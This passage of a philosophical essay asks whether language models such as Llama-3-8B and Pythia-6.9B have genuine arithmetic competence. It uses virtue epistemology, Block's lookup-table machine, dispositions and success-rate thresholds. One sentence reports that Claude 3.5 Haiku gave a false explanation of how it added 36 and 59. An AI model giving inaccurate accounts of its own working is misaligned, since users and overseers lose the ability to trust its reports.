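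In a language model, the seat of a competence would be the trained weights, and the situation would include the wording of the problem. When Llama-3-8B solves a multiplication in Python code but fails on the same one in words, its weights are the same both times. So the model could have the competence and still fail because of the wording, as a good driver might fail in a storm. But this defence works only if we say in advance which wordings are fair tests, because otherwise we could blame the situation for every wrong answer.

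This account doesn't require the seat to be a single mechanism. Driving involves steering, braking and judging distances, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing a later book by Sosa, places the seat of driving competence in the driver's brain, nervous system and body. *No Work for Epistemic Dispositions* quotes definitions of intellectual virtue from Sosa and from John Greco, another leading virtue epistemologist. Both definitions also identify a virtue by its results, which are believing correctly for Sosa and reliably achieving some result for Greco, and neither specifies how the believer's mind must produce them.

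### Credit for a catch

Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, starts from credit. When we say that someone knows something, he argues, we are partly giving them credit for getting it right. A person deserves credit of a certain kind for an action only if three conditions hold:

- The action has value of that kind.
- The action is the person's own.
- The person's relevant abilities are an important part of the explanation of the action.

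Greco illustrates the third condition with the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. In one case, Griffey runs towards the wall, leaps and catches the ball. In another, he trips and falls, and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. He catches the ball both times but earns credit only for the first catch. If a poor fielder made the same leaping catch, the fans would put it down largely to luck. Pythia-6.9B gets only 4% of subtractions right, so a correct answer from it is rather like the poor fielder's catch.

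Every event has many causes, so Greco has to say when ability is an important one. He thinks this depends on what is abnormal and on what interests us. Sparks explain a fire in a car, but not one in a welding shop, where sparks are always flying. Chance and coincidence can likewise displace ability as the important cause. Someone whose lottery ticket has odds of ten million to one against winning has excellent reasons to believe it will lose, but she may still not know that it will. If she reads the result in a newspaper, she does know. Someone who reads the right time from a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier doesn't know the time, even though he has used his eyes and his judgement properly.

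Greco comes closest to requiring a single procedure when he says that the reliability must belong to the believer and not to a process or method, because a person might hit on a good method by accident. But this condition is about whose ability it is, and the ability can still have many parts. Greco himself writes of the dispositions, in the plural, that make a person reliable. A heuristic neuron is a permanent part of the model, so its contribution is not an accident in this sense.

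Greco also does not require people to know how they arrive at their beliefs, since they rarely have any view about it. He requires only that the belief come from dispositions they show when they are trying to believe the truth. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would therefore not disqualify it from credit for the answer.

In *Knowledge and success from ability* (2009), Greco treats knowledge as one case of success through ability and says that one purpose of the concept of knowledge is to flag good sources of information. A collection of rules could serve that purpose as well as an equally reliable algorithm. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* argues that the idea of ability behind theories like Greco's doesn't work for practical skills. If so, skills such as archery and baseball are poor guides to knowledge. Arithmetic is itself a skill, so the objection would apply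 to it directly.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts a stricter virtue theory from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Under this theory, a model knows something only if truthfulness alone motivates its belief. Probably no language model meets this condition, because pretraining rewards the most likely continuation of a text whether or not it is true. A model that ran a perfect algorithm would be just as unlikely to meet it.

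Fierro and colleagues say that nobody has settled how to test for intellectual virtue in a model, but they suggest using interpretability to separate recall from guessing. They also cite researchers who set aside facts that a model could predict without seeing a critical part of the question. An equivalent test in arithmetic would hide one of the numbers. If a model still answered 0 to a division problem when the second number was hidden, it would be relying on how common that answer is.

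### One disposition with many bases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the basis of a disposition with the example of a glass vase, which is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure. A single disposition can depend on many parts. A suspension bridge can carry traffic because of its many cables, none of which could carry any alone.

Someone who never learned to multiply might still know a trick for multiplying by 9, another for multiplying by 11, and the squares up to 20 by heart. Each of these gives complete answers to its own problems, and if the person forgets the trick for 9, the others still work. We would probably say this person can do a few kinds of multiplication, but we would hesitate to say they can multiply.

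On the voting account, a model's heuristics are more like the cables, because each answer depends on many neurons, none of which can subtract alone. The disposition to answer 226 − 68 with 158 therefore belongs to the whole model, as does the broader disposition to subtract.

The ablation experiments fit this picture fairly well, because the model got only some of the matching sums wrong when all the neurons for one heuristic were removed. If each heuristic were a separate trick, the model should have got nearly all of them wrong. Overlapping tricks could also explain the result, since the remaining tricks could still answer some of the same sums. At least one type of heuristic does work like a trick. A neuron that favours 0 whenever the two numbers are equal supplies the whole answer to 301 subtractions, from 0 − 0 to 300 − 300.

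Even unrelated abilities can be described as a single disposition. Someone who can add and juggle has a disposition to succeed at "adding or juggling", but nobody would call that one competence. Subtraction is a better candidate because people had reasons to group subtraction problems together before anyone tested a model on them. The parts of a single competence must also contribute to the same successes, as the cables do but adding and juggling do not.

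### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known argument that inner organization matters dates from 1981. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacks the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He describes a machine that has this capacity without any intelligence:

1. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. A very large team lists every one in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
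2. Someone types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues like this for the rest of the hour.

The machine replies sensibly to everything, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Its behaviour could match that of an intelligent being, so the difference must lie in how it produces that behaviour.

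Nobody could build this machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a conversation lasts a hundred sentences, it would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. In arithmetic, a machine of this kind is often easy to build. A table of all additions up to 300 fits on an ordinary computer, although one for numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries.

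Block explicitly denies that intelligence needs one particular kind of processing, though his argument is sometimes taken to favour a unified procedure. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work differently, as if engineers had made other design choices. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His machine example rules out only one of many ways of producing behaviour as a basis for intelligence.

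Block can't say exactly what the machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing and suggests that it may have something to do with abstract principles of problem solving and learning. He doubts that unintelligent imitators all have the same defect. A computer that predicted your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body would not be looking anything up, but he thinks it arguably wouldn't be intelligent either. That example also counts against the idea that a unified procedure is sufficient for intelligence, since solving the same equations again and again is a highly unified procedure.

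Intelligence is also a stronger notion than competence. A printed table of sums gives the right answer whenever someone consults it, so it has a competence on a purely dispositional definition, but most people would rather credit whoever compiled it. Sosa quotes Aristotle on the similar case of someone who produces a grammatical sentence under another person's supervision, which doesn't show proficiency in grammar. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that even his brilliant moves are no evidence that he can play.

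Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it. Its skill would then not be borrowed from anyone, so the only thing wrong with it would be that its processing is so elementary.

### How far a bag of heuristics resembles the machine

Block also considers a machine with fewer stored conversations and a "bag of tricks". He takes the tricks from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. The program looked for key words and ranked them, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" triggered a reply about fathers and not one about everybody. It also turned "you" into "I", and it used a stock reply when nothing else worked. Block thinks such tricks could save memory without making the machine any smarter.

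Weizenbaum's verdict on his rules does not carry over to heuristic neurons, because the rules work by hiding the fact that the program has no answer. The program can ask what else comes to mind when you think of your father, whatever the truth about him is. A neuron that promotes results ending in 8 for 226 − 68 uses a property that the correct answer must have, and other neurons can narrow the result further.

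A heuristic also covers far more cases than a stored reply. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, counting both orders. The model also uses it to work out the year of a journal volume. Block's machine would need a separate stored reply for each of these cases.

It is harder to say whether a model's answers are its own. Its training text contains many sums that people worked out, and some of its answers may simply repeat them. Learning from other people's work isn't a defect in itself. Block accepts that a machine built to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as ours is our own despite our parents' part in it. The question is whether a model can go beyond its examples. The small network that Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained could, but nobody has been able to run the same test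 on Llama.

The model resembles Block's machine most in division, where the neurons that respond to a few unrelated results look more like pieces of a stored table than the range and remainder neurons do. It would therefore be a mistake to judge all bags of heuristics alike, even within one model.

### Principles and parallel mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding by how a model is organized internally. At the lowest, the model has a single representation for the many ways of referring to one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. At the next, it connects such representations into facts. At the highest, which they call principled understanding, it stops relying on memorized facts and uses a compact circuit that generates them.

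The main example is a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon got all its training examples right but still did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers had penalized large weights, which favours simpler solutions. They switched off different components at different points in training and found that a circuit for rotating numbers on circles had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorization. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as the penalty removed the memorized answers.

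This is good evidence that inner organization matters to competence, because the network scored equally well on its training examples before and after the change, and only the later network could add numbers it hadn't seen. But the circuit responsible combines five frequencies, none of which reliably identifies the answer by itself. It can count as one principle or as five partial methods that correct one another, depending on how closely we look. The network improved because its parts now applied to every sum, and a well-designed collection of heuristics could have that property too.

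Large models are less tidy. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel and mostly independently, some of them general and others little more than memorized text. These mechanisms can interfere with each other. In logic problems, researchers found a circuit that tracks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if it starts from an absurd premise, such as that all apples are vegetables.

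Beckmann and Queloz see this mixture as a reason for distrust. Even broad success doesn't show whether a model relies on a few unifying mechanisms or many shallow ones, and a bad mechanism may override a good one on the next problem. They accept that models may have some understanding, but argue that it is hidden among simpler methods and can't support the trust we place in minds that explain a lot with a few principles.

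The worry about trust is sound, but it doesn't show that competence requires a single procedure. If we know that a system carries out column addition correctly, we can predict that it will get untested sums right. With an ensemble, we have to test many regions of the domain and look for places where the parts interfere. A single procedure makes a competence much easier to recognize, which may be why having one seems essential. The logic example shows a more serious problem, because a mechanism that other parts often override doesn't give the whole system a stable disposition to succeed.

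### How people do sums

People also mix their methods. An adult adding 6 + 7 may remember 13, or may recall that 6 + 6 is 12 and add 1. For 36 + 59, many people would add 60 and subtract 1. Someone who sees 17 × 43 = 732 can reject it without multiplying, because the product of two odd numbers is odd.

Psychologists have studied this variety for decades. Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues reported in 1996 that adults don't always retrieve the answer from memory, even when adding single digits. Robert Siegler has argued that children use several strategies during the same period and gradually change how often they use each one. People still count as competent at addition when they switch between memory, rearrangement and rough checks, so a model doesn't lack competence just because it uses several methods.

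Children's mistakes show that having a single procedure isn't enough either. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton argued in 1978 that many subtraction errors come from consistently following a faulty procedure. In one of the best-known examples, the child subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top. For 226 − 68, this gives 2 in the ones column, 4 in the tens and 2 in the hundreds, or 242 instead of 158. The procedure has definite steps and gives an answer to every subtraction. It is right whenever there is no need to borrow, which for two numbers below 100, with the larger one first, is 3,025 of 5,050 cases, or about 60%. A bag of heuristics that got 96% right would be less unified, but we would have much better reason to say it could subtract.

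The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes the mind as having an adaptive toolbox of heuristics, simple rules that are each suited to certain environments. He argues that a rule that ignores much of the available information can match or outperform a more elaborate method. This fits virtue epistemology, which also ties abilities to environments. In one of Greco's cases, a man correctly identifies a barn in an area full of convincing fake ones. His eyesight is normally reliable, but not in that area, so he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

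A system with several procedures must choose among them, however, and here people have advantages over a model that answers in a single pass. An adult who can't remember 17 × 43 can write out the long multiplication and start again if they notice that the answer has the wrong parity. They can also tell when a problem is too hard to do in their head. Beckmann and Queloz similarly say that people can override their heuristics and look for simpler explanations. They see early signs of self-monitoring in models, but only as isolated checks.

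Sosa's account includes these abilities. In his interview with Marshall, he describes a hunter, Diana, who may hit a distant animal in poor light through superb skill with the bow. Her shot is apt, but if the risk of missing was too high, she chose it badly and would have done better to wait. A fully apt shot also requires competence in judging when to shoot. He makes the same distinction between a quiz-show contestant who guesses in the hope of being right and someone who answers only when they expect to be right through competence.

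A single-pass answer is at best like Diana's long shot. The model can't set the problem aside or work it out on paper, and it gives a most likely next token whether or not it has a good basis for one. A user might be able to spot a doubtful answer from the model's probabilities, but the model still gives that answer. This limits the kind of credit the model can earn, but it can still earn some. A person given one second per sum couldn't fall back on long multiplication or check their results either, and we would still credit their quick right answers to skill. If the model may write out its working, a fair comparison is a person with pencil and paper.

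### Conditions for an ensemble

On an intermediate view, a collection of rules is a competence if training or practice has selected the rules together for success, and if they cover the whole domain and combine reliably.

Selection is the easiest of these conditions to satisfy. Training adjusts all of a model's weights together, according to how well the whole model predicts the next token. But training can also select a shortcut, such as answering 0 to every division problem if that is often right. It is also unclear whether selection is necessary. If an accident produced an exact copy of Llama, the copy would add just as well. Someone who thinks that aims come from a history of selection would say that the copy doesn't have addition as an aim and so can't succeed at it. If competence depends only on what a system is disposed to do, the copy is as competent as the original. Selection therefore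 bears on whether a system has an aim, but it is little evidence of how reliably the system achieves it.

Requiring coverage excludes the network that always answers 0, as long as we fix the domain beforehand. Otherwise, any system would pass if we chose as its domain the problems it happens to get right. The rules must also give correct answers, since a rule can apply to a problem and still get it wrong, as the faulty subtraction procedure does with 226 − 68.

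Competence without a single procedure therefore depends mostly on whether the heuristics combine reliably. Adding up their votes isn't enough, since a language model does that for poems as well as for sums. The total has to favour the right answer, and for a reason that carries over to other problems. Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 misreads 59 as 49, which gives 85, and then adds an extra ten by mistake. Its answer, 95, is correct only by luck, like the shot of the archer whose arrow one gust of wind blew off course and another blew back. On most other sums only one of the mistakes would occur, and the answer would be wrong.

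Cancelling errors can also be part of a competence. When a model computes a sum by combining waves of different frequencies, the waves' errors cancel as part of how the method works, and they do so on other sums too. To distinguish this from accidental cancelling, researchers could disturb one component slightly and see whether the others still produce the right answer, both for the original sum and for similar ones.

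The three conditions are still too weak, because a complete table of stored sums can satisfy them all. Its compilers chose the entries together so that the answers would be right, the entries cover the domain, and the search reliably finds the right one. It would also be easy to store every answer in three tables and take a majority vote, which would meet the objection that nothing in a single table really combines. Anyone who agrees with Block that such a machine deserves no credit also needs to require that most of the parts contribute to many different problems.

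This condition can be met to different degrees, since a rule can apply to half of all sums, to 200 of them or to only one. It allows stored answers, because a person can use a memorized one-digit sum in any column of any addition. A model's small tables can play the same role if its other components use them just as generally.

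## How much failure a competence can survive

Llama-3-8B gets about 3% of additions wrong with numbers up to 300, and few people would conclude that it can't add. Few would say that Pythia-6.9B can subtract, since it gets 96% of subtractions wrong. Many results lie between these two, so anyone defining competence has to explain how much failure rules it out, and whether there is a sharp limit.

### Success in a suitable proportion of cases

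Philosophers have faced a similar problem with simple dispositions such as fragility. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) argue that no single statement of the form "it would break if someone dropped it" is enough to define fragility. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter discusses one of their examples, a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and force. The block isn't fragile, although one way of dropping it would break it. Conversely, a crystal glass can be fragile even if it would survive one particular kind of fall.

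Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the specific cases. A case might be a drop from one metre onto a hard floor for fragility, or one sum in one wording for addition. A single answer, right or wrong, therefore doesn't settle whether a system can add. The proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another.

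Vetter objects that "suitable" needs explaining. A typical fragile thing might break in 70% of drops, but a man disposed to become violent in the evening might do so on only a third of evenings. If we count every situation a glass could be in, including sitting safely in a cupboard, it might break in less than 1% of them. The proposal gives us a scale, but no threshold above which something has the disposition.

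Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, applies the same idea to abilities. On this account, people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Some abilities, such as hearing, depend on an outside trigger instead of an intention. A prompt could be the trigger for a language model, so the account can apply to models without assuming that they intend anything. Jaster distinguishes this proportion from a track record of actual successes, which is only evidence of it. A model's score on 100 test questions is such a track record.

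The quality of a performance can matter as well as its frequency. Jaster offers a simple model of how to combine them:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

Here R measures reliability, A measures the average quality of the performances, and the context determines the weights m and n. An archer's ability depends mostly on R, and a pianist's mostly on A. In arithmetic, an answer that is 10 too high is worthless on an invoice but may be good enough for an estimate. When adding numbers up to 99, GPT-J is right 80.5% of the time, and most of its errors are off by exactly 10. If all its wrong answers were numbers, about 95% of its answers would be right or off by exactly 10.

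Carlotta Pavese argued in 2017 that we can say one person knows how to do something "in part", or "better" than someone else, without implying that knowing comes in degrees. Knowing in part may mean knowing part of the answer to the question of how to do it, and knowing better may mean knowing a better answer. In either case, a person either knows that answer or doesn't. Someone who has learned only to multiply by 9 and 11 would then have complete knowledge of a small part of multiplication. This suggests checking whether a model does a smaller task well before crediting it with a weak grasp of a larger one.

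### Reliability, breadth and robustness

A single percentage can hide differences in three things:

- Reliability is how often a system succeeds within a given range of conditions.
- Breadth is how wide a range it can cover at a given level of reliability.
- Robustness is how much disturbance its successes can withstand.

We can write reliability as a weighted success rate:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

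Each p is the success rate under one set of conditions, and each w is the weight we give to those conditions. The weights add up to 1.

GPT-J's accuracy at addition depends heavily on how it is tested. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5% with a short instruction in the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues measured only 23% with bare prompts and numbers up to 300. Because both the range of numbers and the prompt differed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

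Suppose that the prompt made no difference. Nikankin and colleagues left out answers above about 520, which GPT-J doesn't write as single tokens, and this leaves about 87,300 sums. In 10,000 of them, both numbers are below 100. To score 23% overall, GPT-J would have to get about 16% of the other sums right. Its reliability then depends on how we weight the two groups:

| Choice of range and weights | Weight of sums with both numbers below 100 | Weight of other sums | Reliability |
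|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers up to 99 | 1 | 0 | 80.5% |
| Numbers up to 300, all sums equal | 0.11 | 0.89 | 23% |
| Numbers up to 300, mostly small | 0.90 | 0.10 | 74% |

On this assumption, GPT-J deserves a fair amount of credit for adding two-digit numbers and very little for adding three-digit ones. If the missing instruction caused most of the drop, GPT-J's ability may be broader than we would infer from the 23%, but less robust to changes in the prompt.

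An ability can be more reliable without being broader. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, imagines two surgeons who perform the same operation. One succeeds more often overall and the other succeeds more often with one type of patient, so each is more able in one sense.

Kikkert also separates how widely an act is available from how much control a person has over it. A learner driver may park with good control in an easy space, where small changes would make no difference, but be unable to park in most other places. Anyone can roll a number below six with a fair die, but no one controls the result, so the 83% success rate is compatible with having no competence.

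Kikkert holds that people exercise an ability only if they would also have succeeded in all the most similar situations. One reason is that small risks add up. If a translator has a 1% chance of getting each sentence wrong, and the errors are independent, a 100-sentence text will be free of mistakes only 37% of the time. We might credit the translator with each correct sentence but attribute a perfect translation of the whole text partly to luck.

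Two systems with the same success rate can also fail in different ways. One might always get the same 3% of sums wrong, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any sum. A language model that always prints its most probable token is like the first system, so its users could in principle learn which sums to avoid. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, argues more generally that the fallibility of an ability is not the proportion of attempts that fail.

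Robustness is hard to measure in a model because we have to decide which disturbances are fair. Switching off a few well-chosen neurons can destroy Pythia's arithmetic, but few human skills would survive similarly targeted brain damage. Rewording a question is a fairer test. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiplication falls by about 30 percentage points when the questions are word problems instead of Python code.

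### What the scores for each operation show

The scores Nikankin and colleagues report for the four operations are hard to compare because some operations include many more easy questions than others. The last column of this table gives the score a simple shortcut would get on the same questions.

| Operation | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Shortcut alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
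| Addition | 30% | 23% | 97% | 97% | 1% |
| Subtraction | 4% | 9% | 96% | 99% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 27% | 46% | 84% | 99% | 34% for Pythia and GPT-J, 21% for Llama |
| Division | 75% | 64% | 92% | 73% | 75% |

The shortcut for addition is to repeat the other number when one number is 0. The shortcut for subtraction is to repeat the first number when the second is 0, and to answer 0 when the two are equal. The shortcut for multiplication covers only questions in which one number is 0 or 1. These questions are common because the researchers left out products too large for a single token. The largest number that fits in a single token is smaller for Pythia and GPT-J, so easy questions make up more of their test.

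The shortcut for division is to answer 0 if the first number is smaller than the second, and 1 otherwise. Excluding division by 0, there are 90,300 possible questions. The answer is 0 in 45,150 and 1 in 22,650, so this rule gets 75% right. That matches Pythia's score, beats GPT-J's and narrowly beats Llama-3-70B's.

This doesn't prove that Pythia uses the rule. If it got every question with the answer 0 right, it must also have got about half of the others right, so it wasn't just printing 0. But its score gives no reason to think it can do more than tell which of two numbers is larger. Its 4% score on subtraction is further evidence that it has little general ability to calculate.

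We can also work out the least a model must have done without the shortcut. If R is its score and S is the shortcut's score, it must have got at least

(R − S) / (1 − S)

of the remaining questions right. For Llama-3-8B, this is about 80% in multiplication and 68% in division. It therefore deserves credit for dividing as well as for comparing sizes, though less than its 92% suggests. For Pythia's division the minimum is about 0.

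Llama-3-8B's 97% on addition and 84% on multiplication also cover very different ranges. The addition test includes all 90,601 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, while the multiplication test includes only the 5,800 or so pairs whose product is below 1,000. The model is therefore less reliable at multiplication, even over a much narrower range. It deserves considerable credit for multiplying small numbers, but the 84% is no evidence that it could multiply 226 by 68.

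Llama-3-70B's low division score is harder to explain, since the model gets 99% of multiplications right. The prompts don't specify that the answer should be rounded down, so some of its errors may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question. We need to know which task the model was doing before we count those answers as failures.

### The generality problem

This difficulty also arises in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected in 1998 that every particular process belongs to many types, some reliable and some not. When someone looks out of a window and concludes that there is a maple tree outside, the process is an example of eyesight, of eyesight in daylight, and of recognizing trees by their leaves. Reliabilists have to say which type determines whether the belief is justified,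 and Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilists have no principled way to choose.

Suppose that Llama-3-8B answers 17 × 43 with 731. We could describe what it did in several ways:

- As multiplication in symbols with a product below 1,000, its success rate is 84%.
- On a different set of 2,520 multiplications in symbols, Naganna and colleagues measured 75.4%.
- On the same 2,520 questions in Python code, the rate was 96.9%.
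- As an answer to this exact question, its success rate is 100% if the model always prints its most probable token.

If competence required 90% accuracy, the model would count as competent under the last two descriptions but not the first two. The last description is clearly too narrow, because every right answer would count as competent under it. Descriptions such as "single-pass arithmetic" are too broad, because Pythia's addition and subtraction would get the same verdict.

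One way to decide which answers to judge together is to group those that the same internal process produces. Interpretability research makes this more practical for models than for people. Llama-3-8B uses partly different neurons for each operation, which is a reason to judge addition and multiplication separately. There is also reason to judge problems written in symbols, code and words together, because the model uses many of the same neurons for all three.

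This reply works best if the model uses a unified algorithm, because the same process then handles every sum. In a bag of heuristics, each sum activates its own combination of neurons. If we group only sums with exactly the same combination, the groups may be so small that we are again judging single questions. Grouping all the sums that draw on the same collection of heuristics would include those where the heuristics combine badly. The generality problem is therefore harder to solve for a bag of heuristics than for an algorithm.

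Kikkert accepts that whether someone has exercised an ability depends on how we describe the ability. In one example, the archer Artemis hits an ordinary target, unaware that a force field protects all the others. She has exercised her ability to hit targets, but not an ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings. Similarly, a right answer in code could show that a model can multiply in code, but not that it can multiply however someone words the question. This avoids a contradiction, but we still have to decide which ability matters.

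### Addition up to a limit

Even a perfect record leaves open which task a system is performing. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in 1982 with a function he called "quus". Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. The function is

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All of this person's past answers fit both addition and quus. If we now ask for 68 + 57, they will probably say 125. Kripke asks what fact about them makes 125 the correct continuation rather than 5, the answer quus gives.

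An obvious answer is that they are disposed to say 125. Kripke replies that people's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If they mean whatever function fits the answers they are disposed to give, then their mistakes become correct values of some other function.

The same problem arises for any system with a limit. Imagine one that adds perfectly when both numbers are below 100 and otherwise always fails. It gets 100% of sums right when the numbers go up to 99, 11% when they go up to 300, and 1% when they go up to 999. Its success rate approaches zero as the range grows. The same is true of every person and every calculator, because each has some limit. If we judged the ability to add by the success rate over all of the infinitely many pairs of numbers, counted equally, we would have to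 conclude that no person or calculator can add.

A common reply is to idealize by saying that "a person can add" means they would give the right sum if they had enough time, memory and attention. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exception* defends a dispositional account of meaning. If certain other philosophers are also right about dispositions, this account implies that claims about meaning are equivalent to claims about one particular kind of disposition. Kripke objects to idealizing because we don't know what someone with a vastly enlarged brain would do. If we stipulate that they would give the sum, we have assumed that they were adding all along.

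The reply is fairly convincing for column addition. With more paper and time, a person could repeat the same steps on longer numbers, so it's clear what continuing in the same way would mean. The reply is less convincing for a model that answers in a single pass. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to a sum of 4,000, and Llama 3 has no single token for that number. Making the model larger wouldn't determine which new heuristics it would learn.

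A more modest idealization would remove the noise but keep the range fixed. If the model adds by rotation, we can imagine it putting each number in exactly the right place on its circles and estimating the sum's size exactly. It would then always be right within its range, and its actual errors would count as failed attempts to add. If the model uses a bag of heuristics, we can imagine every neuron responding exactly as its label describes, but their combined outputs might still favour a wrong number.

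Researchers could test this by replacing the neurons' real activity with idealized activity and checking whether accuracy rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar experiment with regular waves, and GPT-J's neurons did worse at addition with the waves than with their real inputs, though the waves may have been a poor fit.

### When credit lapses

The simplest rule would be a fixed threshold. If competence required a success rate of 95%, Llama-3-8B would be competent at addition and subtraction but not at multiplication or division. The rule is clear, but any exact figure is arbitrary, since a model at 94.9% is hardly different from one at 95.1%. A model that gets 97% of sums right would also pass on single sums but fail on pages of 20, because it would complete only 54% of those pages without a mistake if its errors were independent.

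For Jaster, the threshold depends on the context. Someone who has driven only once or twice would be right to say that they can drive if a car needs moving across an empty car park, and right to say that they can't if it needs driving across a city. Their skill is the same in both cases, but the standard is higher in the second. Similarly, the same height can count as tall for a two-year-old but not for a basketball player.

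The cost of errors offers one answer to Vetter's question of what a proportion should be suitable for. If a wrong answer costs c times as much as a right answer gains, relying on the system pays on average only when its success rate is above

c / (1 + c)

If an error does 9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, a model needs to be right at least 90% of the time. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%. Llama-3-8B's addition meets the 90% threshold but not the 99% one. Its multiplication meets neither, though it would pass if an error did only 4 times as much harm. These thresholds are a good guide to when we should trust a model, but credit is partly for what the model has already done. It would be odd if a correct answer became less of an achievement because someone later used it where errors do more harm.

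A third view is that credit has no threshold and shrinks as competence does. This avoids arbitrary cut-offs and fits the way reliability, breadth and robustness vary by degree. But it is hard to apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model knows that 226 − 68 is 158. It can also give some credit to successes that deserve none. For example, someone who rolls a die has an 83% chance of getting a number below six, but deserves no credit for getting one.

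These views differ most over a correct answer near the edge of a system's range. Suppose GPT-J correctly answers 104 + 93 = 197. It does well when both numbers are below 100, and perhaps gets only 16% of other sums right. Under a fixed threshold, it would get credit for 99 + 93 but none for 104 + 93, although the sums are nearly the same. If context sets the threshold, the answer might get credit as an estimate but not as an accounting entry. If credit declines gradually, the model gets some for 197, but less than for a sum well inside its range.

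But a low success rate doesn't always reduce credit. A high jumper who clears a personal best after nine failed attempts gets more credit for that jump than for the easy ones. The jump comes from the same skill she uses to clear lower bars reliably, so it isn't a fluke. This fits Greco's view that credit depends on whether ability explains the success, so we can't tell from a success rate alone how much credit a particular answer deserves.

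The explanation for GPT-J's correct answer to 104 + 93 may differ from digit to digit. The model's errors with larger numbers are nearly always multiples of 10, so its last digit is usually right even when the answer is wrong. The 7 in 197 is therefore probably due to competence. The 9 is more doubtful, since the model could easily have answered 187 or 207. Researchers could test this by changing the two numbers slightly, or adding a little noise to the model's internal activity, and checking whether the tens digit stays correct.
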